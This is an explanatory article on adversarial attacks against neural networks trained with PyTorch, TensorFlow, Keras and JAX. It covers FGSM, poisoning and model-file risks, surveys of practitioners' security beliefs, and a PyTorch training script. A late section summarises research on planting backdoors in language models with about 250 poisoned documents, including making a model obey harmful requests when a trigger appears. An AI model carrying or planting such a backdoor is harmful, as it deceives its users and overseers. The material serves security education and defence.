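# Adversarial Robustness in Deep-Learning Frameworks: What Is Built In and What Developers Assume

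## Frameworks, defaults and adversarial robustness

A deep-learning framework, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras or JAX, is a software library for building and training neural networks. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a trained network keeps its accuracy when an attacker chooses its inputs within stated limits. Ordinary training with a framework's tools can make a network accurate on a chosen set of data, but it does not make the network robust, so a developer who wants robustness has to add it. In interviews published in 2020, many security analysts said they believed the frameworks already supplied this protection.

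The weakness is older than any of these four libraries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to 1988 and describes 2004 work on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks.

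### What a framework supplies

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training is a search for weights that give a low error on example data. In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) describe the parts their library provides for that search. Tensors are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and the library provides fast operations on them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is a tensor of 3,072 numbers. Layers, such as convolutions, are reusable pieces of a network, each with its own weights and a rule for turning an input into an output. A data loader shuffles the examples and supplies them in batches.

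The part that matters most here is automatic differentiation. As the developer's program runs, PyTorch builds a representation of the calculation. It then works backwards from the final number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer was, and computes the gradient: how fast the loss would change with a small change in each number that went in. An optimiser uses that gradient to adjust the weights. In its simplest form, with θ for the weights, r for the step size and J for the loss on an input x with correct label y, one training step is

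new θ = θ − r · ∇θ J(θ, x, y)

and training repeats it many thousands of times.

Everything else is the developer's choice: the data, the shape of the network, the loss, and the tests used to judge the result. Paszke and colleagues made this a principle, letting users replace any component and taking care "not to impose any particular solution". Their example is a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other with two loss functions, which would be hard to build in a rigid library. The same freedom lets a developer include attacks in the training loop, but the training step above does not require it, because J measures the error only on the unaltered x. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain that standard supervised training does not require the learned function to resist attack, so the developer must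 add that requirement to the training procedure somehow.

### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The change can be visible, as when stickers on a road sign mislead a classifier. Introductory accounts often say that the change must be invisible, which is too narrow for general use. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM*, for example, describes such inputs as indistinguishable to the human eye.

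Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained model then behaves normally except on images with that pattern. A data loader cannot distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, and the optimiser lowers the loss on both.

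Whether a model is robust depends on the attacker, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For an image classifier, a complete threat model could be "The attacker wants any wrong answer, has the weights, and can change each pixel by at most 8/255." A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, ranging from control of the training data or source code down to query access.

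Real attackers need not follow the threat model that a researcher finds convenient. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which 100 of 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain were adversarial. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring pictures, without using gradients.

Two measurements follow from these definitions. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack. It is meaningful only when reported with that attack, because a model can keep high accuracy under a weak attack and lose most of it under a stronger one. Many published defences looked robust until they were tested against stronger attacks.

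### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the attack that most newcomers meet first. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights to reduce the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the input to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

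Here x′ is the adversarial example and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

The framework does nearly all the work. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial on PyTorch's own documentation site, marks the image as something that needs a gradient, runs the usual backward pass, adds the signed gradient and clips the result to the permitted range of 0 to 1. The target is a small network from PyTorch's example code that reads the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Its accuracy on the 10,000 test images falls as ε grows:

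| ε (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 98.73% |
| 0.05 | 96.30% |
| 0.10 | 90.59% |
| 0.15 | 77.93% |
| 0.20 | 55.79% |
| 0.25 | 32.54% |
| 0.30 | 16.54% |

Inkawhich notes that the noise starts to show at about 0.15, and that a person can still read the digits at 0.3. An attacker who must stay unnoticed can therefore do only limited damage to this network with this method. Digits are an easy case, however. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The figures in the table are also only upper bounds on accuracy against a white-box attacker at each ε, because FGSM takes a single step, and stronger methods that take many smaller ones, such as projected gradient descent, could lower accuracy further.

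A linear classifier makes it easy to see why such small changes can do so much. Suppose it takes the 3,072 numbers of a 32-by-32 colour image, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant to get a score:

s = w·x + b

A positive score means class A. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score s into a confidence in A, so a score of 0.9 means 71% confidence. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01 and the attacker can change each input by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

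To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. For a linear classifier FGSM yields exactly this change, since the gradient of the loss points against the weights. Each input then takes ε times the size of its weight off the score, and the losses all add up:

shift = ε × (mean absolute weight) × (number of inputs) = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

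The score drops from 0.9 to about −0.06, so confidence in A drops from 71% to 48% and the decision flips. This calculation ignores pixel limits, such as the fact that a black pixel cannot get darker. The limits could matter here because the attack only narrowly succeeds. If they reduced the shift by more than about 7%, the original decision would stand.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01 and each input moved up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, less than a fiftieth of the attacker's. A developer who finds a model steady on noisy images has therefore learned very little about its adversarial robustness. With weights of the same average size, doubling the number of inputs also doubles the attacker's shift, although no single pixel changes more than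 before.

The effect is just as large on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier like the one in the example, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

From results like these they argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this as the generally accepted explanation at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against it by examining how a network's output changes along the straight line from an input to its FGSM counterpart. If the explanation were right, both points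 would lie in one region where the network is linear. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for linear classifiers, but it may not explain why FGSM also works on deep networks.

### Three things called security

Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning from those that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks, and leave the traditional kind to other taxonomies. For framework users, it helps to split the traditional kind in two. This gives three kinds of protection that share one name: correct predictions under attack, safe handling of model files, and framework code without ordinary bugs.

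Model files are a risk because developers rarely train everything themselves. They download checkpoints, which are files that hold a model's saved weights and sometimes its code or training state. Many PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when a file is loaded. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), a set of recommendations for model publishers, warns that binary model files are dangerous because it is hard to verify that their contents are safe. TensorFlow's security policy goes further, describing models as programs and treating the use of an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. Such an attack harms the computer that runs the model, and the model's predictions may still be accurate.

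Ordinary bugs are programming mistakes of the kind any large library contains. TensorFlow's advisory list includes a null pointer error in GIF decoding that affected versions up to 1.12, and a buffer overflow in a summation routine. GitLab's PyTorch advisories include a bug in a pooling function in version 2.6.0 that an attacker with local access could use for denial of service. A corrected version of the library fixes such bugs.

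Protecting against one of malicious model files, software bugs and adversarial inputs does not protect against the other two. Inkawhich's tutorial loads its digit network in PyTorch's restricted mode, which accepts weights and refuses arbitrary code, yet the network's accuracy under attack still falls to 16.54%. Conversely, an attacker could take a network with excellent robust accuracy, save it as a pickle file and add an instruction to copy the user's passwords. The instruction would run during loading, before the network processed any images. Upgrading past TensorFlow 1.12 removed the GIF error, but an adversarial image can be a well-formed GIF, which the repaired decoder reads correctly and the network still misclassifies. When TensorFlow's maintainers list GIF and PNG among the formats that are safe to accept from strangers, they are referring to the decoders, not the network's predictions.

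The line between unsafe files and bugs is less clear in practice. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw in the restricted loading mode through which a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run code. This was a bug because the mode exists to prevent such things, and its severity score was 8.8 out of 10. By contrast, GitLab's page for an earlier report about unsafe loading in PyTorch's distributed computing tools marks the report as withdrawn because it described known functionality.

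Whether a problem counts as a vulnerability therefore depends on what the maintainers have promised to prevent. TensorFlow's maintainers accept a report only if the problem arises in a use they have described as safe, and their policy does not mention adversarial examples. PyTorch's *Security Policy* includes guidance for users on preparing their models against bad inputs, but excludes that whole subject, along with untrusted models, from what the maintainers consider vulnerabilities in PyTorch. If a developer found that FGSM defeats a network trained with either library, the finding would not qualify as a vulnerability in that library.

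### Defaults

A default is what software does when the developer sets no option. Many developers never change defaults, either because they do not know the option exists or because they assume the software's makers have already chosen the prudent setting. A protection that is on by default covers all of these developers, while one that must be switched on covers mainly those who already know about the danger. Makers often leave protections off for the sake of speed. TensorFlow, for example, includes a server that lets several machines share a computation. Its maintainers explain in their security policy that, "for performance reasons", the default server has no authorization protocol and sends its messages unencrypted. It accepts connections from anywhere and executes whatever it receives without checks, so anybody who can reach it over the network can run code with the privileges of the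 person who started it. The maintainers warn in the same policy that the server is for internal communication only.

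## What engineers and security staff believe the frameworks protect against

A missing protection does more harm when the software's users do not know it is missing. Engineers who believe that the framework has already dealt with attacks will not add a defence or decide that its drawbacks are too great, as they could if they knew that ordinary training leaves a network open to attack.

The main evidence that people hold this belief comes from a Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems from attack.

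### The Microsoft interviews

Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. The researchers classed 22 of them as working in security-sensitive fields, such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. The other six worked in areas such as publishing, urban planning and food processing. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though at some, one person did both jobs. They chose organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning. All 28 were also familiar with the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's set of practices for finding flaws in software before it reaches customers.

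Sixteen organisations built their models with frameworks such as Keras, TensorFlow or PyTorch. Ten relied on machine learning as a service, in which a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft supplies models and training tools over the internet. Two built their systems from scratch.

Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch to be inherently secure against adversarial manipulation, and thought somebody had already tested them against such attacks. The FGSM attack on Inkawhich's digit network shows that the algorithms are not inherently secure. The analysts were closer to the truth about testing, since researchers had been attacking neural networks for years by 2020, but networks with ordinary training did badly against those attacks.

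Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have been used to traditional software and so assumed that a library from a company like Facebook or Google had already been through security testing. The researchers qualify this explanation with "perhaps" and report no evidence that would test it.

The explanation is plausible because the assumption is sensible for ordinary bugs. Once the maintainers fix a bug, the new version protects everyone who installs it. But a weakness to adversarial examples arises again each time a developer trains a network on unaltered examples.

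Customers of cloud services expected something similar from their suppliers. One respondent who used machine learning as a service said they "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". A paying customer can ask the provider what it promises, but the nearest equivalent for users of TensorFlow or PyTorch is the maintainers' security policy, which contains no promise of robust predictions.

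### How far the finding reaches

Kumar and colleagues attribute this belief to security analysts, not to the engineers who train models. One engineer they quote held nearly the opposite view, saying "I don't expect any system to be immune from spoofing", and wanted to know how the system would perform under attack and what the worst outcome could be. One remark does not show what engineers in general thought, but it is a reason not to extend the finding to them.

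Kumar and colleagues also give no count of the analysts who held this belief, so "many" in 28 organisations could mean eight people or twenty. The sample left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were headquartered in the United States or Europe. It also leaned towards security-sensitive fields, which could bias the result in either direction. Organisations in these fields should be more alert to attacks than most, which would make misplaced trust rarer among them. But they also employ many people with a background in traditional security, the group Kumar and colleagues expect to hold the belief.

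The paper gives two figures for organisations without the right tools to secure their models. The introduction has 25 of 28 (89%), while the findings have 22 of 25 (88%), leaving out three government bodies that did not give a satisfactory answer. The larger figure probably counts those three as lacking tools, although Kumar and colleagues do not explain it. If all three did have suitable tools, the share would be 22 of 28, or 79%, so 22 of 25 is the safer figure.

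Other answers from the same interviews suggest that false belief was only part of the problem. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, yet only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst worried most about malware and spear-phishing (fraudulent email written for a particular victim) and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". When the researchers asked which attack would do the most harm, ten respondents chose data poisoning, six model stealing (copying a model by sending it many inputs and recording the answers), and only two adversarial examples.

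### Four reasons for having no defence

An organisation may leave its models undefended for quite different reasons:

- Its staff believe that something already protects the models.
- They have never thought about attacks on models.
- They know about the attacks and judge the risk to be low.
- They would like a defence but have no time, money or instruction to build one.

The same organisation can have several of these at once. Separating them is still useful, because a clear warning in a framework's documentation might correct a false belief but would not give anyone more time.

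Five later studies help to tell them apart. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) and *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) used long interviews. The other three used questionnaires. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked practitioners which attacks worried them and why. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked what an outsider could reach in respondents' systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a study at Carnegie Mellon University, compared respondents' concern about attacks with their professional background.

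| Study | Participants | Method and recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues, 2022 | 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees | Interviews of about 40 minutes with a drawing task; mainly direct messages to start-ups |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 data scientists and engineers on five continents | Interviews of about 80 minutes; the freelancing site Upwork |
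| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries | Anonymous questionnaire; personal contacts and online communities |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 practitioners, of whom 201 answered every question | Anonymous questionnaire; social media and online communities |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 professionals in security or machine learning | Ten-minute online survey; a 2023 conference and a university alumni board |

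None of these samples is random. Publication years can also mislead about when the answers were given. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be a few years older than the paper. Bieringer and colleagues date their interviews to 2019 but say that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to interview remotely, so at least one of those statements is wrong.

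None of the five gives a figure for how many people thought a framework protected their models, so they provide only indirect evidence on the Microsoft finding, by showing what else practitioners believed.

### Trust in the wrong kind of protection

Nine of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed believed that techniques they already used protected their models from attack. The researchers did not check whether the techniques would work, so some of the nine may have been right, but the defences participants described give reason for doubt. All 13 who mentioned any defence named an ordinary security measure such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing. Only eight mentioned something that could make an attack on the model itself harder, and they had often adopted it for another purpose.

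One participant, for example, collected the inputs on which the model was least certain and added them to the training data for a second version. Bieringer and colleagues count retraining as a defence because it can make attacks harder, but this participant used it to improve the model, with no attacker in mind. If an attacker had supplied the uncertain inputs, the same procedure could have added them to the training set.

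Several participants answered questions about attacks on machine learning by talking about conventional security. When the interviewers raised adversarial examples, one person said that an attacker would need to know "which keys we use", meaning the codes that control access to a system. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module, but the researchers meant the kind that comes from poisoned data. A third said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the company's network. However, the data came from users, so an attacker could upload poisoned examples as a user.

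The remark about Google's cloud comes closest to what the Microsoft researchers heard. A poisoned example uploaded by a user with a valid account passes through Google's servers as normal data, even if the customer is right to trust Google's security staff to protect those servers.

Mink and colleagues found the same mistake among their participants. A data scientist and manager who worked on models that predicted property prices and credit scores was not very worried about attacks, because the company's security team would be the first line of defence. A security team can keep strangers out, but clients had permission to query these models, and a dishonest client could try to extract information about the training data. Another participant thought that only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could attack with adversarial examples. However, the company offered its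 models through a public interface, which is all the access a black-box attacker needs.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants mixed up adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other and involve no attacker. Someone who makes this mistake could hear that PyTorch supports adversarial networks and think this is a security feature.

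There is good evidence that practitioners trust protections that do not cover the model. In the interviews, model builders who had this trust usually placed it in their company's security team, access controls or cloud provider. Neither group of researchers reports participants who placed the same trust in TensorFlow or PyTorch.

Some evidence suggests that practitioners do not assume the frameworks protect them. When Mink and colleagues asked participants how they would add a defence, many said they would look for a ready-made one, but none of them knew of or used such a tool. Several wished that popular libraries included defences they could import, so they presumably did not think the libraries already did. However, the interviewers had explained the attacks by then, so the answers may not show what participants would have assumed before the interview.

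### Attacks that nobody had considered

Nearly half of Mink and colleagues' participants did not know about attacks on models, and only one had ever implemented a defence. One data scientist knew about security problems with data but said of problems with models that "this is the first time I'm hearing about these things". Bieringer and colleagues asked 15 participants to draw a machine-learning project and then discuss possible threats to it. Five did not mention attacks on the model until the interviewers brought them up.

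Boenisch and colleagues' 2021 survey, *I never thought about securing my machine learning systems*, found low overall awareness among 83 participants, according to Grosse and colleagues. Kakkad and colleagues put the number of participants at 72. The awareness score also covered privacy and ordinary cybersecurity, so a person could score low and still have heard of adversarial examples. The survey is therefore weaker evidence on this point than the interviews.

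Mink and colleagues traced the lack of awareness to the way practitioners learn. Their participants mostly studied what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered the subject in university courses and could name a threat to real systems, but none of the three could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had come across the subject by chance in a podcast or on social media.

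Ordinary testing did not fill the gap, since only one participant had evaluated a model for its weakness to attack before release. The others relied on measures such as clean accuracy. One team did try to break its own model, with a data scientist promising colleagues a treat if they could find an input that defeated it. This is useful for finding careless errors, but it is a poor substitute for a gradient-based attack, for much the same reason that random noise is.

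It can be hard to tell whether someone believes in a protection or has never thought about the attack. Someone who has never heard of adversarial examples cannot have a view on whether Keras stops them, but if an interviewer describes the attack and asks about Keras, that person may answer from a general sense that Google's software is secure. Some of the analysts in the Microsoft interviews may have been in this position, since only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the subject. If so, it would be more accurate to call them unaware than misinformed, because they had no settled belief about frameworks until someone asked.

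### Risks judged to be low

Other practitioners know about the attacks but do not expect to suffer one. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people how likely it was that someone would attack their AI systems within 12 months. About half (49.6%) answered low or very low, and 17.2% answered high or very high.

The researchers also described individual attacks, without naming them, and asked participants to explain why each was or was not relevant to their work. To check that participants were reading carefully, the researchers added an invented threat in which training data could delete a model before it was trained. Some participants worried about this too, but on average participants rated it well below the real attacks.

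The free-text answers are the best evidence on why people dismiss a threat. These were the most common reasons for calling two of the attacks irrelevant, counted by the number of replies:

| Reason | Data poisoning | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could not reach the data | 14 | 11 |
| The attack does not fit this use of the model | 9 | 10 |
| No attacker would have the motive or ability | 8 | 7 |
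| A human checks the data | 5 | not among the top reasons |
| Some other defence is in place | 5 | 4 |
| The attack is hard to carry out | not among the top reasons | 3 |

Most people who dismissed adversarial examples thought that the attack could not happen to them or would not benefit the attacker. Few dismissed them because they thought they had a defence. Seven of the 15 practitioners interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues had similar doubts about attackers. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anybody would gain by fooling the company's model.

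Some of these judgements rest on mistakes. One participant listed access controls, logging, monitoring and encryption as defences against adversarial examples. Five other replies on adversarial examples were about the quality of the training data, which these attacks do not change. Fewer people therefore judged the risk low for good reasons than the table suggests.

Some practitioners are probably right to think their systems face little risk from outsiders. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems an outsider could reach. A quarter (25.1%) said that outsiders could not reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model, although employees and clients might still have access. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders only submit inputs and see the results, which is enough for a black-box attack. Only 4.1% reported conditions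 that would allow a white-box attack.

Claims that outsiders cannot reach the training data deserve more suspicion. Of the 271 practitioners, 71.6% said outsiders had no access, but about 42% of that group took at least some of their training data from public sources, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of it from there. An attacker who cannot open the company's stored copy may still plant examples on a website before the company collects them.

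Reports of real attacks are rare, which helps explain the lack of concern. In the 2022 survey, 17.3% of participants said someone had bypassed one of their AI systems, but Grosse and colleagues could identify only five of the incidents as attacks on a model. Two of those five involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that may have been accidents. In one of the clearer cases, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels. These low numbers are weak evidence of safety, however, because few people look for attacks. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for them.

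In the 2022 survey, participants who said they knew about attacks on models rated each of the five real attacks as more relevant than other participants did. Knowledge may make people more concerned, but the paper notes that people who already worry about attacks also have more reason to study them.

Kakkad and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among their 12 professionals. They found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The probability of seeing such a strong association by chance was 0.017 for education in security and 0.035 for work in security, both below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and 0.056 for work in machine learning, just above it. The researchers ran six of these tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the cut-off to about 0.008,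 which neither security result would meet.

This link between security and concern does not necessarily contradict the Microsoft interviews, where security analysts were the ones who trusted the frameworks, because the two groups were different. At least seven of Kakkad and colleagues' 12 participants had worked in both security and machine learning, whereas Kumar and colleagues describe analysts whose experience was mostly with traditional software. A person can also worry about attacks in general and still assume that a well-known library resists them.

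### No time, money or instruction

The people Mink and colleagues interviewed often liked the idea of a defence once they understood the attacks, but explained why they were unlikely to build one. One engineer said that projects were so short that they left no time or energy for security. Another said they would need time to understand the defences before adding any. A participant who worked on military data estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year.

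Some defences also lower a model's accuracy, and participants disagreed about whether that was acceptable. One thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project. Another, thinking of a bank, said that less accurate predictions would mean less money and that the security staff would have to adapt. Kakkad and colleagues found the same worry in their small sample, where about two-thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy.

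In most companies, nobody had the job of defending models. Only one of Mink and colleagues' participants, a defence contractor, reported having a team for it. Several others said the job belonged to the security programmers, the IT department, the web developers or someone else. Four of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study also placed the responsibility elsewhere, for example with clients or other teams. Companies had not always chosen this arrangement deliberately. Data scientists and security staff often worked separately, and one data scientist had never shared a project with the security team.

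Together, these answers and the Microsoft interviews describe a gap that each group could expect another to fill. Engineers leave the models' security to security staff, security analysts trust the frameworks, cloud customers trust their providers, and the maintainers of TensorFlow and PyTorch do not promise robust predictions. No study has followed all these groups inside one organisation. The findings come from different companies in different years, so how often these patterns occur together is unknown.

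### What a built-in defence would change

A change to the popular libraries would reach a large share of the people in these studies. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 88.8% of practitioners used open-source code to develop their models, usually along with code they had written themselves (90.5%), and 36.5% used proprietary tools. Nearly half (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, which means training them further on new data. The researchers asked about code because an attacker could tamper with a library, for example to change the order in which training examples arrive. They did not ask what practitioners thought the libraries protected against, so the survey measures how widely practitioners use such code but not how much they trust it.

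How much a built-in defence would help depends on why a developer has none. An optional defence would save time for developers who already wanted one, but only a default would reach those who had never heard of the attacks. One of Mink and colleagues' participants thought that even a mention of the attacks by a library as popular as TensorFlow would spread awareness widely. If a default defence reduced accuracy, however, developers with good reason to think their risk is low would get no benefit in return, and many would probably turn it off.

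The analysts in the Microsoft interviews expected security against manipulation in general, but any real defence works against a particular threat model. They would be partly wrong even if a framework trained networks to resist small changes to pixels, because those networks could still learn a backdoor from poisoned data. An analyst who heard that the framework was now "robust" might also stop checking where the data came from.

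## What a standard training script protects by default

The ordinary training script below uses PyTorch to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It leaves most options at their defaults, so it shows what an analyst who trusts the framework is relying on.

```python
import torch
from torch import nn
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader
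from torchvision import datasets, models, transforms

augment = transforms.Compose([
    transforms.RandomCrop(32, padding=4),
    transforms.RandomHorizontalFlip(),
    transforms.ToTensor()])
train = datasets.CIFAR10("data", train=True, download=True, transform=augment)
test = datasets.CIFAR10("data", train=False, transform=transforms.ToTensor())

model = models.resnet18(num_classes=10)
loss_fn = nn.CrossEntropyLoss()
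optimiser = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.1, momentum=0.9)

for epoch in range(30):
    model.train()
    for x, y in DataLoader(train, batch_size=128, shuffle=True):
        optimiser.zero_grad()
        loss_fn(model(x), y).backward()
        optimiser.step()

model.eval()
correct = 0
with torch.no_grad():
    for x, y in DataLoader(test, batch_size=128):
        correct += (model(x).argmax(dim=1) == y).sum().item()
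print(correct / len(test))

torch.save(model.state_dict(), "model.pt")
```

The script loads 50,000 training images, randomly alters them, and uses them to train ResNet-18, a common image network. After 30 passes through the data, it measures clean accuracy on the other 10,000 images and saves the weights.

With n for the number of training examples, the script looks for the weights θ that minimise

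(1/n) · Σ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

This is the average loss on the training data as given. Every label yᵢ counts as correct, and there is no penalty for misclassifying an image that an attacker could make by slightly altering xᵢ. Adversarial training changes the objective by replacing each xᵢ with an attacked version.

### The same steps in Keras and JAX

A Keras version of the script, running on TensorFlow, would be shorter because Keras's `fit` method contains the training loop. JAX provides arrays, automatic differentiation and compilation. Its users usually add Flax for layers and Optax for losses and optimisers, and take a data loader from another library. With the usual classification loss, all three versions minimise the same average loss.

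Each framework also offers features whose names or descriptions can sound protective. This is what happens when the developer sets no option for them:

| Feature | PyTorch | Keras | JAX with Flax and Optax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | Off | Off | Off |
| Dropout | Only if the network has a dropout layer | Only if the network has a dropout layer | Only if the network has a dropout layer |
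| Weight decay | Off in SGD and Adam; 0.01 in AdamW | Off in SGD and Adam; 0.004 in AdamW | Off in SGD and Adam; 0.0001 in AdamW |
| Label smoothing | Off | Off | Off |
| Gradient clipping | Off | Off | Off |
| Spectral normalisation | Off | Off | Off |
| Attacked inputs during training | None | None | None |

Of the optimisers SGD, Adam and AdamW, only AdamW applies weight decay by default. The numbers are the defaults in each function's definition, which a new release can change. Ready-made networks can also include features such as dropout, which is in the VGG networks in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, but not in ResNet-18.

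### Loading the data

The script's first data-handling line includes a protection. When torchvision downloads CIFAR-10, it computes a checksum, a short code derived from the archive's contents, and rejects the archive if the code does not match a stored value. This protects the computer as well as the data, because the archive stores its images in pickle files, which can run code when loaded. But the check only confirms that the archive is the same one the maintainers recorded, so it cannot detect labels that were already false. `ImageFolder`, torchvision's usual class for loading a developer's own images, has no stored checksum to compare them with.

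Opening image files from strangers is a separate risk to the computer. TensorFlow lists GIF and PNG among the formats that are safe to accept from strangers, but not JPEG, the usual format for photographs. Its maintainers advise users to process every unlisted format in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage malicious code can do. The list applies only to TensorFlow's own decoders. CraftedSignal, a security alert feed, describes a flaw in torchvision up to version 0.28.0 that could let a malicious GIF crash the program or expose nearby memory.

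Neither a checksum nor a sound decoder stops poisoned examples in a well-formed file. An experiment on language models suggests that a few such examples can still have an effect in a very large dataset.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned data a backdoor needs as models and datasets grow. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount.

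The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers trained every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

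To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

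Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In both cases the clean data did not contain the trigger, which may be why adding more of it did little to weaken the attack.

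The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more poison. It did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Neither test covered image classifiers, so the figure of 250 cannot be assumed to apply to CIFAR-10. The result does show that a tiny percentage of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

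### Augmentation

The script randomly shifts each training image by up to four pixels and flips half of the images from left to right. Developers use this kind of augmentation to help a network generalise, because a cat shifted by a few pixels should still be classified as a cat. PyTorch does not apply it by default, but many scripts include it.

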